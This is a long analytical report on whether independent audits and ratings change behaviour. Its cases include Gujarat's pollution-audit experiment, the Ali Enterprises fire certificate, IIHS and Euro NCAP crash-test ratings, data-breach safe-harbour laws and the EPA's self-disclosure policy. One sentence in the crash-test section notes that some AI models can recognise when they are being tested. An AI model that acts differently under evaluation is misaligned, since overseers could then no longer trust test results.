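Truthful reports reduce pollution only if someone acts on them. In the final survey, pollution at plants under the new audit system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that the economists belong to, reports a 28% fall. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste removes from water, fell from about 300 milligrams per litre to about 150, still well above the limit of 30 for plants whose wastewater gets no further treatment.

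The fall came mostly from water pollution. The estimated effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could also be due to chance.

The Board's penalties explain how pollution could fall without many more plants complying. The Board had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, but it reserved such measures mainly for the worst offenders. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when they found one at more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from a truthful audit, and they seem to have made nearly all the reductions in pollution. Many of them could pollute much less and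 still be over the limit.

Much of the effect came from extreme polluters, so the average depends on a few plants with very high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and high readings for other pollutants too. Their argument is reasonable, but the size of the fall is still much less certain than the improvement in auditors' honesty.

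The researchers also tested extra government inspections at a randomly chosen half of a larger sample of plants. Annual inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 per plant and citations more than doubled, but the costliest penalties did not increase significantly. Preliminary results showed that pollution fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the audit reform's, so it does not prove that better audits work better than more inspections. The results do suggest that checking has less influence when serious penalties rarely follow, and that extra inspections may not always work as well as California's random ones did.

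### How far the result applies elsewhere

Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. But auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before the bonus. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have worked, since auditors could have taken the money without reporting more accurately. Re-checks alone might also have had little effect, because a plant could still have hired an auditor known to be lenient.

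A government that copies only the cheapest part of the package therefore can't be sure of getting the same result. Gujarat's old rules already required auditors to rotate and threatened to strike off those who cheated, but these measures were not enough. Rotation is popular elsewhere too, and three former heads of the US financial regulator argued for it when Congress was reforming company audits in 2002. But it does little good if the client also chooses the next auditor.

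The researchers estimate that proper audits cost about $400 more per plant each year and re-checks another $180. They tentatively value the reduction in pollution at about $7,300 per plant, using pollution charges from China and Colombia. But about $4,500 of that comes from lower particulates, and the experiment found no clear effect on air pollution. The remaining $2,800 or so would still exceed the cost of the audits and re-checks, though the estimate leaves out what plants spent on reducing pollution.

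The result is harder to apply to voluntary rewards, because the audits in Gujarat were compulsory and a bad one could lead to closure. A firm that fails an audit in a voluntary scheme loses only its reward, and it can leave if the auditors become strict. Honest auditing might then shrink the scheme instead of making its members safer. Even in Gujarat, about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, often without punishment.

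Pollution is also unusually easy to check. An engineer can take a second sample from the same pipe ten days later and compare the results. An auditor can't measure the risk of a refinery explosion that directly. A second auditor can test whether an alarm works or a valve closes, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's safety system is adequate. In that case, paying auditors to agree with the second auditor would reward them for guessing that auditor's opinion.

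The experiment also lasted only two years. The researchers acknowledge that over a longer period the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

### What happened to the reform

Gujarat adopted much of the new system statewide in January 2015. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, by the experiment's funder, 3ie, the revised scheme assigned auditors at random, set their fees in advance and had academic experts re-check their work. J-PAL reports that new software makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them. The plants still pay the auditors, but at a fixed price. Neither account lists the bonus for accuracy among the adopted changes, and J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, describes the changes as part of what the experiment had tested. The Board was still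 assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to an order summarised in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

It is unclear whether the audits remained reliable. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether the state could supervise such a system on a large scale. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), gives some support to that doubt. It covers 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six calculated the total amount of air pollution, and five of those got it wrong. The audits' pollution readings also differed from those of the Board's inspectors and of automatic monitors. CAG concluded that the scheme's purpose "is defeated".

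That verdict is harsher than the evidence supports. The state government replied that auditors could judge compliance without the missing figures, because its limits apply to the concentration of pollutants, not the total amount. CAG did not report whether the mismatched readings were too low, which is what matters for judging honesty. CAG also looked largely at power stations, refineries and other big plants, which the experiment had left out.

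CAG's figures on the Board are more worrying. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of pollution permits the Board had granted rose from 9,251 to 30,964, while the samples it collected each year rose only from 19,567 to 24,542. The state also abolished 223 of the Board's posts in 2018. Plants in the experiment cleaned up because they expected the Board to act on what auditors found, and an overstretched Board is less able to do so.

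India has since made random assignment national policy through the Environment Audit Rules, issued by its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025). The rules also bar auditors from checking businesses in which they have a financial interest. *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reports that the environment minister promoted the audits in June 2026 as a way to enforce environmental standards. But the rules leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. They also include audits assigned by the company itself among an auditor's duties, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues for a pooled fund, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

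A regulator can track some pollutants without relying on an auditor's visits. J-PAL describes a later experiment in Surat in which factories used monitors that sent live particulate readings to the regulator. Half of the factories also joined a market for pollution permits and cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the rest.

### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, reported that three weeks earlier the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions, including safety.

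Clean Clothes Campaign's *Statement on the twelfth anniversary of the Ali Enterprises fire* blames managers for letting people work without functioning emergency exits, and clothing brands for relying on faulty audits. An article carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) argues that the certificate itself did harm, because once the factory was officially safe, neither its owners nor its main customer, the German retailer KiK, had an incentive to improve it. In 2018 eight human rights, labour and consumer groups filed a complaint against the auditor RINA with the Italian body that handles such cases under international guidelines for business, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA* (2018).

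RINA (2018) replied that it had audited the factory in two stages and that the factory met the standard at the time. It accepted that evidence collected after the fire suggested the factory no longer met the standard two months after the assessment. The retailer KiK wrote in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that another auditor had visited four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety problems remained. KiK said it had placed its orders in good faith.

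Two months is a short time for a factory to go from meeting a standard to having no working emergency exits. RINA's account is possible, because a manager can lock a door or block a stairway the day after an auditor leaves, but it is at least as plausible that the auditors missed something or saw a factory prepared for their visit. None of these accounts shows that RINA was lenient to keep a client, so the case is weaker evidence about conflicts of interest than the Gujarat experiment. Even if RINA's account is right, KiK learned very little from the certificate about the conditions in which people were sewing its clothes. An unannounced second visit soon after the audit, like those in Gujarat, could have shown whether the exits worked while there was still time to fix them.

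## Crash-test ratings for cars

An auditor who visits a factory sees it on only one day, and the managers often know the date in advance. Crash testers have an easier job because they can run a finished car into a barrier.

In the United States, the best-known ratings come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers. IIHS grades cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each of several tests. The best performers earn a Top Safety Pick award, or Top Safety Pick+ if they meet a stricter standard. In Europe, Euro NCAP, whose members include governments and motoring clubs, awards up to five stars. Cars must meet legal safety standards to be sold, but no law requires an award or a fifth star. Carmakers pursue these ratings for sales and reputation, and according to IIHS's *Who we are*, they design cars with the tests in mind.

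### What a good rating does for sales

On 14 August 2012 IIHS published the first results of a new crash test, and Volvo's S60 was one of only two cars out of 11 to earn a good rating. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) reports that the 158 American dealers who gave sales figures sold 267 S60s in the week before the announcement and 376 in the week after, an increase of 41%.

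That figure is probably too high, because Volvo's sales were poor the week before. Among the 156 dealers with figures for four weeks, S60 sales rose only 16% between the week of 29 July and the week after the announcement. The rating seems to have changed which Volvo people bought. The S60's share of Volvo's sales rose from 31% in the two weeks before the announcement week to 40% in that week and the next. But Volvo's total sales were slightly lower in the second two weeks, so the survey does not show that the company sold more cars.

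### Who chooses the cars and who pays

IIHS chooses which models to test and favours those with a large market share, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2017), though a maker can nominate others. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, the institute buys cars from dealers like any other customer, and the maker reimburses it only for tests the maker requested outside the regular schedule. The insurers who fund IIHS also pay for many of the injuries in real crashes, so they have little to gain from a lenient test.

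The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) lets carmakers run some of the tests themselves. According to its *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), the carmaker submits video, damage measurements and readings from the dummy's sensors, and IIHS assigns the rating. Under that policy, IIHS always ran the headlight tests and the newest frontal test itself.

Euro NCAP relies more on carmakers' money. Under its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), a member, a carmaker or another organisation can nominate a model. Whoever nominates it pays for the tests and normally chooses the laboratory. This resembles Gujarat's old audit system, which also had a weak rotation rule. Euro NCAP bars a brand from using the same laboratory more than three times in a row, but lets the maker propose the next one.

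The stronger safeguards concern the test car, which must be a randomly selected production car identical to those on sale. If anyone finds a prototype part in it, Euro NCAP orders a new test at the maker's expense and selects the maker's next two models in a way that is harder to prepare for, such as from dealers' stock at least a month after customers start receiving them. A laboratory also has less freedom than an auditor to be lenient, because it follows a published procedure and takes its readings from instruments.

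### The small-overlap test and the passenger's side

Since 1995, IIHS had crashed cars into a barrier that overlapped 40% of the front. By 2012, nearly every car earned a good rating in this moderate-overlap test, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS researchers found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars involved only the front corner, as when a car clips a tree. Such a crash largely misses the structure that absorbs the energy of a wider impact. In 2012, IIHS introduced a small-overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph.

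In the first results, only three of the 11 luxury and near-luxury cars were rated good or acceptable, and four were rated poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4 (Claims Journal, 2012).

Within about two years, 13 carmakers had redesigned models to do better in the small overlap crash test, according to *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014). They reinforced the cabin, added energy-absorbing structures to the fenders, or added parts that pushed the car sideways, away from the barrier. A common measure of success is intrusion, or how far the crash pushes parts of the car into the cabin. A redesign of Hyundai's Tucson cut intrusion from 16 inches to at most six, and the car's rating went from poor to good, according to Autoblog (2015).

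IIHS then ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one did well enough for a good rating. The table gives the results from IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

| Model | Passenger-side result | Compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | About the same |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Same structure, but the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags |
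| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | About the same |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the pillar holding the door tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

Only the RAV4 and the Rogue had visible differences between their left and right structures. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical even after engineers removed the bumper covers. IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only, a difference that an inspector with a checklist would have missed.

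IIHS also ran the older moderate-overlap test on the passenger's side of a RAV4 and a CR-V, and both did well enough for a good rating. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, pointed out that makers sell many models worldwide, and that testers in countries with right-hand-drive cars run the moderate-overlap test on that side. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test at all. Two cars are a small sample, but the RAV4 protected its front passenger well in the moderate-overlap test, which some testers already ran on that side, and badly in the small-overlap test, which had been run only on the driver's side.

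The gap between the two sides is also some of the best evidence that the rating changed what makers did. The untested side of a car shows roughly how the tested side would have performed without the rating, whereas researchers who study safety certificates have to look for similar uncertified firms. General progress in car design should have helped both sides. The two sides are not exactly comparable, because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side. But three of the seven SUVs had similar structural performance on both sides, so this bracing is unlikely to explain a difference of 13 inches.

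IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. This made sense because every car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. Still, more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014. A buyer who saw a good rating had no reason to suspect that it covered only the driver's seat.

In October 2017, 16 months after reporting a gap between driver-side and passenger-side protection, IIHS launched a passenger-side rating and required an acceptable or good result for the 2018 Top Safety Pick+ award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that ten of the first 13 cars were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. None was rated marginal or poor for structure, though intrusion in the Mazda 6 reached 9 inches on the passenger's side, compared with 5 on the driver's.

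The improvement from one in seven to ten in 13 overstates how fast makers responded, because IIHS tested small SUVs in 2016 and midsize cars in 2017. Some of the midsize cars may already have protected passengers well. Mueller did see signs that makers had improved many of the airbags with the new test in mind, along with a test the government was considering. Structural changes can take longer, and the Forester kept its marginal rating through the 2018 model year. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that by March 2023 virtually every car the institute tested was rated good on both sides.

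### Deaths in real crashes

A better rating could still be worth little if cars did well only against a laboratory barrier. Teoh and Lund examined this in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* for the side-impact test, in which a moving barrier about as high as the front of an SUV hits the driver's side at 31 mph. They studied 1997 to 2009 models that all had standard side airbags, to isolate what a better rating added beyond the airbags. For each rating, they divided the number of drivers killed in left-side crashes from 2000 to 2009 by the estimated number involved in such crashes. The last column adjusts for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

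| Driver-only rating | Drivers in left-side crashes | Drivers killed | Deaths per 100,000 | Adjusted risk compared with poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 163,657 | 150 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 32,390 | 44 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 52,072 | 99 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 18,433 | 64 | 347 | n/a |

When Teoh and Lund analyzed the parts of the rating together, only the strength of the car's structure still predicted deaths. Carmakers therefore earned good ratings at least partly by building cars that resisted crushing, which was the purpose of the test.

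However, the 70% may be too high. Per registered vehicle, occupants of good-rated models were 68% less likely to die in impacts on their own side of the car, but they were also 65% less likely to die in rear impacts. Teoh and Lund argue that a strong cabin helps in many kinds of crash. That is convincing for frontal crashes, but a side-test rating should be a much weaker predictor of survival in a rear impact. Good-rated models may also have been newer, with other safety improvements, or had more careful drivers. The table counts deaths per crash, which adjusts for how often people crash but not for how severe the crashes are.

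Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, used a similar method for the driver-side small-overlap test. In frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The figure was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% difference was not statistically significant.

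These effects look small because the crash records do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the study had to count all frontal crashes. Suppose a quarter of frontal deaths in poor-rated vehicles happen in small-overlap crashes, and a good rating makes no difference in the rest. A 12% reduction overall would then mean 48% fewer deaths in small-overlap crashes. That figure would be lower if the stronger cabins also helped in other frontal crashes.

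IIHS employees did both studies, and IIHS has an interest in showing that its ratings work. But the data on deaths come from government records, which neither IIHS nor the carmakers control.

### Keeping a rating from going stale

Once every car gets top marks, a rating no longer rewards improvement. IIHS responds by adding tests, toughening existing ones and dropping those that nearly every car passes. It ended the original side test in 2022 and the original moderate-overlap test in 2024, according to its 2025 history of the ratings. The replacement side test involves 82% more crash energy.

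Crash tests can be slow to change. Virtually all cars had earned good ratings in the moderate-overlap test since the 2013 model year, so for about a decade the test stayed in use without separating safer cars from more dangerous ones. IIHS also didn't put a dummy in the back seat for that test until 2022. By then, improvements in structures, airbags and seat belts had mostly benefited people in the front, according to Auto Connected Car News' *IIHS Top Safety Pick Winners Protect Back Seat Riders in 2025* (2025).

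Since then, IIHS has raised the requirement in steps. In 2025, a car needed an acceptable result in the updated test for Top Safety Pick and a good one for Top Safety Pick+. The 2026 criteria, published in March 2026, require a good result for either award. Even so, 63 models had qualified by then, compared with 48 at the same point in 2025, though none were minivans. Hyundai changed the rear seat-belt buckles in its Palisade in November 2025, and IIHS gives Top Safety Pick+ to Palisades built after the change but no award to earlier ones.

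A tester can use injury data to find out what its old test missed, as IIHS did for its newest whiplash test. IIHS stopped rating head restraints in 2022 because virtually every car earned a good rating, but insurance claims for neck injuries still differed between models. Its engineers tested seats from 36 models at three speeds, looked for measurements that matched the claims, and built the new test around them. Only four of the first 18 small SUVs tested earned a good rating (IIHS, 2026).

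Euro NCAP now revises its rules every three years, and Euro NCAP (2025) calls the 2026 revision the largest since 2009. Each car gets a score for safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and help after a crash. Under Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), five stars will eventually require 80% in all four categories. Excellent driver aids therefore cannot make up for a weak cabin, although a surplus of up to five points can count towards a related category. A car also cannot earn five stars if any part of a dummy's body gets the worst result in an official crash-protection test. These rules are stricter than averaging the scores but less strict than England's all-or-nothing maternity scheme, because a car that just misses five stars can still earn four.

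Makers have some time to adapt because the thresholds for five stars rise gradually, from 60% for safe driving and 70% for crash avoidance in 2026 to 80% for both by 2028. Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) reports that the first two cars rated under the new rules, from BMW and Zeekr, both earned five stars. Two cars are too few to show whether the thresholds are demanding enough.

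### Why ratings work unusually well for cars

In a crash test, the tester controls the crash. Engineers know how a collapsing cabin injures people and can measure the collapse in inches. These facts make Arbel's claim that companies cannot reliably fake prestige more plausible for cars than for many other products.

Real crashes are also common enough to check the ratings against. Teoh and Lund had data on 357 driver deaths from one kind of crash, whereas a hundred refineries might have one disaster in a decade. Without data from real crashes, IIHS could not have known that small-overlap crashes were still killing drivers of good-rated cars, or that some top-rated seats protected necks better than others.

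Buyers can easily overlook that a car's rating is useful only for comparing it with cars of similar size. In a frontal test the car hits a fixed barrier, so the energy of the crash depends on the car's own weight. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* therefore warns against using the ratings to compare a small car with a large one.

Ratings also increasingly cover systems that depend on software, such as automatic braking. Unlike a steel pillar, software could in principle behave differently on a test track, and some AI models can recognise when they are being tested. Euro NCAP checks that a test car has the latest software and publishes the version number. From 2026 it also evaluates driver-assistance systems on ordinary roads, checking whether cars read speed limits correctly and whether their warnings and steering interventions annoy drivers.

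## Legal protection for companies that follow a recognised standard

Some American states have safe harbour laws for companies that hold personal data. If a company followed a recognised security standard before hackers broke in, it has some protection when the victims sue. A carmaker, by contrast, can win a top safety award and still lose in court when one of its cars injures someone. Safe harbours cost the state almost nothing, but victims of a data breach may lose some or all of their compensation.

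### Ohio's defence for companies with a security programme

Ohio's law was the first of its kind in the country, according to Blank Rome's *Ohio's Data Protection Act*. Governor John Kasich signed it on 3 August 2018. *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, by the law firm Vorys, describes the law's purpose as giving organisations a legal incentive to adopt written security programmes.

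To qualify for legal protection under Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business must create, maintain and comply with a written programme that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework. The list includes the cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international ISO 27000 standards. The programme must also suit the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.

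A hospital or bank can qualify for legal protection by following the federal security rules that already bind it, so the reward can improve its security only if it had been neglecting those rules.

Nobody has to approve the programme in advance. The company raises the defence after someone sues, and it must prove that it met every condition. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* warns that this may be hard, because many of the frameworks are general, tend to lack formal certification and change often. Krawiec's objection to rewarding corporate compliance programmes applies here too, since a court must decide after the event whether a programme was real. Ohio's best safeguard is the requirement that the company comply with its own programme, which should exclude programmes that were written down but never followed.

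### One lawsuit with and without the defence

Suppose hackers steal the Social Security numbers of 20,000 customers from an Ohio furniture chain that installs security updates once a month. They use a flaw for which a fix came out ten days earlier, along with urgent public warnings.

Without the defence, the customers have to prove that the chain failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their losses. A jury decides that a careful company would have installed the fix at once and awards $2 million. The customers win another $300,000 because the chain broke a promise in its credit agreement to tell them about any breach within three days.

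With the defence, the chain produces its written programme and update records. An expert testifies that monthly updates reasonably conformed to NIST's framework, which sets no deadline for updates. If the court agrees, the chain owes nothing for its carelessness, even though the customers proved it. It still owes the $300,000, because the defence covers only tort claims, which are claims for wrongful harm such as negligence. If the records instead show that staff skipped updates for months, the defence should fail and the chain should owe the full $2.3 million.

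Even without the law, a company with good security can often defeat a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable care. For such a company, the main benefit of the law is a more predictable result. The law changes who wins mostly where the framework requires less than a jury would.

If the chain has a 1% chance each year of a breach and lawsuit like this one, the defence is worth at most $20,000 a year. That would not pay for a $100,000 security programme, but it might help a security manager who is already asking for one.

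### Narrower protection in Texas

Other states have copied the idea with different rewards. In 2021 Utah created a defence similar to Ohio's, while Connecticut protected companies only from punitive damages, the extra money a court awards to punish a defendant. A Texas law that took effect on 1 September 2025 also protects only against punitive damages, and it covers only smaller businesses (Texas Business and Commerce Code, *Cybersecurity Program*, 2025).

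| | Ohio, 2018 | Texas, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Businesses of any size | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees |
| Protection | Defence against tort claims over poor security | No punitive damages |
| What the programme must contain | Safeguards suited to the company's size, data and resources | Three levels of requirements, by number of employees |
| Frameworks not on the list | Do not count | "Other similar frameworks" count |
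| Time to adopt a revised framework | One year | One year, or longer if the new standard sets a later date |

A Texas business with fewer than 20 employees needs only to meet "simplified requirements", such as password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 employees must meet a basic set of controls from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, and one with 100 or more must follow a full framework. These tiers are a sensible way to include firms that could never pass a full audit. But another clause requires every firm's programme to conform to a recognised framework, and nothing in the law reconciles that clause with the lighter requirements for smaller firms.

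Small firms have some reason to want protection. Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) notes that lawyers now sue small and midsize businesses even over breaches that affect relatively few people. But victims in Texas can still recover their actual losses, so the furniture chain, if it were in Texas and small enough to qualify, would owe its customers the whole $2.3 million. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* argues that the law is so narrow and ambiguous that it barely changes the risks a business faces. The law firm would prefer broader protection, but it is probably right that the incentive is small.

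There is no good evidence that any of these laws has reduced breaches. The Texas law is too new to judge, but Ohio's is old enough for a researcher to compare the change in breaches at Ohio companies with the change in neighbouring states. That comparison would be imperfect because a company that operates in several states is likely to use one security programme everywhere, so any benefit from Ohio's law would also appear in the neighbouring states. Breach records also depend on companies noticing break-ins, so a company that improves its monitoring may report more breaches even if the law has made it safer.

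### How password advice went stale

A safe harbour can only be as good as the standard behind it, and a bad standard can last a long time. For many years, for example, security standards required companies to make people change their passwords every few months, so that a thief who had stolen a password would lose access.

People who have to keep inventing passwords tend to make small changes to the old one, such as replacing "Spring" with "Summer". For *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter wrote software that guessed a user's next password from an earlier one, and tested it on old passwords from more than 7,700 university accounts. If an attacker had a stolen file to check guesses against, the software could work out about 41% of the new passwords within seconds. For 17% of accounts, about five guesses at the login page would be enough. Singh says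 in a public comment to NIST that forced changes can lead someone with a strong random password to replace it with a simpler one that is easier to remember.

NIST reversed its advice in 2017, telling organisations that they "should not" require regular password changes, which in NIST's terminology discourages the practice without prohibiting it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed the wording to "shall not", which prohibits it for any organisation that wants to conform. Organisations must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen a password. They must also reject common or previously stolen passwords, and require at least 15 characters where a password is the only thing a user needs to log in.

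The payment card industry was slower to change its password rules. Businesses that accept cards generally agree by contract to follow its data security standard, PCI DSS. NetSec.news' *Why You Need to Exceed the PCI DSS Password Requirements* lists the rules in the version issued in May 2018, almost a year after NIST's reversal, which still required a new password every 90 days and allowed passwords as short as seven characters. That version remained valid until March 2024.

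Its replacement kept the 90-day rule except for systems that require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone (Cloud Security Alliance's *Goodbye PCI DSS 3.2.1, Hello PCI DSS 4.0*). Where a password is the only check, a business must either force a change every 90 days or continuously analyse the security of its accounts and adjust access, according to an online FAQ by the PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the card standard. From 31 March 2025, the same choice applied to the customers of companies that provide services to card businesses (SecurityMetrics' *Password Updates and Requirements in PCI 4.0.1*). Four months later, NIST banned forced changes, which it had previously only discouraged.

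The PCI Security Standards Council reasonably argues in its defence that NIST's recommendations work as a set, and that a company that only stops forcing password changes would not meet the intent of either standard. A seven-character password that nobody checks against a list of stolen passwords remains unsafe when its owner no longer has to change it. The better practice was to adopt all of NIST's measures together.

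A company that departed from the card industry's old rule took on some risk. Following the rule required no explanation, but a company that departed from it had to document its approach as a "compensating control" and show how it dealt with the danger. If the assessor was not persuaded, the company could be in breach of its card contract.

The outdated rule can also affect a company's legal protection. Ohio lets a company qualify through NIST's general framework alone. In Texas, a business with 100 to 249 employees must also conform to the card standard if that standard applies to it. Such a business could lose its protection from punitive damages if it follows NIST's latest rule and stops forcing password changes, but has neither a second login step nor the continuous analysis. Adding the second step is expensive, but it would satisfy both standards and make the business's accounts safer.

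### Fixed lists, updates and equivalent measures

The general objection to safe harbours is that protection tied to a fixed list discourages methods that are not on it. Suppose a new monitoring tool costing $8,000 a year would halve the Ohio furniture chain's 1% yearly risk. Without the defence, the tool would save the chain an average of $10,000 a year in negligence damages, more than its price. If the chain is confident that the defence will succeed, those savings disappear. The tool would still save $1,500 a year on the contract claim, and perhaps more by avoiding lost customers and repair work, but the chain has much less reason to buy it. The problem is worse if the new method replaces a listed practice, because the chain could lose the defence itself by adopting it. A list of safety tests for AI developers would discourage new methods in the same way.

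A law can name frameworks that other bodies keep up to date. Ohio's and Texas's laws refer to the current version of each framework and give companies time to adopt revisions, so the legislature doesn't have to pass a new law whenever security advice changes. But the requirements improve only as fast as the standards bodies revise their frameworks, and the payment card industry was years behind NIST on passwords. A law can also leave out new frameworks. Texas's law names three that Ohio's does not, including a widely used standard for auditing technology suppliers.

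A law can instead accept equivalent measures, as the current card standard does for its 90-day rule. WithPCI's *8.3.9 If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor* reproduces the rule's stated purpose: "An undetected compromised password/passphrase cannot be used indefinitely." A company can propose its own way of achieving that. This removes much of the penalty for innovation, but somebody has to decide whether the alternative is good enough. In the card industry, an assessor can decide before anything goes wrong.

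Texas accepts "other similar frameworks", but a company may not learn whether its framework is similar enough until a court decides after a breach. A cautious lawyer would probably advise using a framework that the law names. The state could avoid this uncertainty by having an agency approve alternatives in advance, but according to the Texas Legislature's analysis, the bill gives no agency new power to make rules.

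### Leniency for polluters who report themselves

Better evidence on legal leniency comes from pollution control. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Audit Policy, which reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities used the policy between 1997 and 2003.

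Under the EPA's policy, a company must disclose a violation promptly, correct it and take steps to prevent another. The EPA also expects the company to check its own compliance systematically, and says it will generally not refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy does not cover violations similar to others at the same facility within the past several years, or those that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. Ohio's defence, by contrast, becomes useful only after hackers have obtained people's data.

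The company also keeps none of the money it saved by breaking the rules. An EPA penalty has one part that recovers the company's gain and another that punishes the company. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) explains that the policy reduces only the punitive part. If a factory saved $30,000 by delaying a pollution filter and the EPA would normally add a $70,000 punishment, it could pay $30,000 instead of $100,000 by reporting itself. Industry has complained about this limit, but without it a company could profit by breaking the law and then reporting itself.

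Most of the violations companies disclosed were minor. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* reports that Pfaff and Sanchirico examined the cases filed from 1994 to 1999 and found that over 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught. It also found that companies tended to use the policy to disclose reporting violations rather than more serious ones involving emissions or permits.

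Some of this may be superficial compliance, but a missing report can matter, for example when it would have told a factory's neighbours about toxic emissions. A company that searches its records for missing reports may also find faulty equipment and simply repair it. It is therefore more useful to ask what happened at these facilities after they reported their own violations.

### Fewer accidental releases at facilities with clean records

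Michael Toffel, who also worked on the study of California's random inspections, and the legal scholar Jodi Short examined this question using facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They describe the study in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), a working paper that they developed into a 2011 journal article.

Toffel and Short matched each facility that disclosed a violation with facilities in the same industry that had not disclosed one. Matched facilities had exactly the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. This produced a sample of 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed violations. Toffel and Short used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups for up to five years after the disclosure.

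The researchers measured environmental performance by "one-time releases", which are escapes of toxic chemicals outside normal operations, such as from a ruptured tank. Regulators and company managers had told them that internal audits could prevent such accidents. Only some facilities had to report these releases, so this part of the study used a smaller group. The table shows how much the disclosing facilities changed relative to their matches. A clean record means no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before it.

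| | All disclosing facilities | Clean record | Earlier violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental toxic releases | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, not statistically significant |
| Government inspections | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No significant change |

The 20% fall amounts to about one fewer accidental release every three years at a facility that had been averaging 1.7 a year. This is a substantial improvement in actual pollution rather than in documents. Toffel and Short also checked whether accidents had already been falling faster at the disclosing facilities in the two years before disclosure, and found no significant difference.

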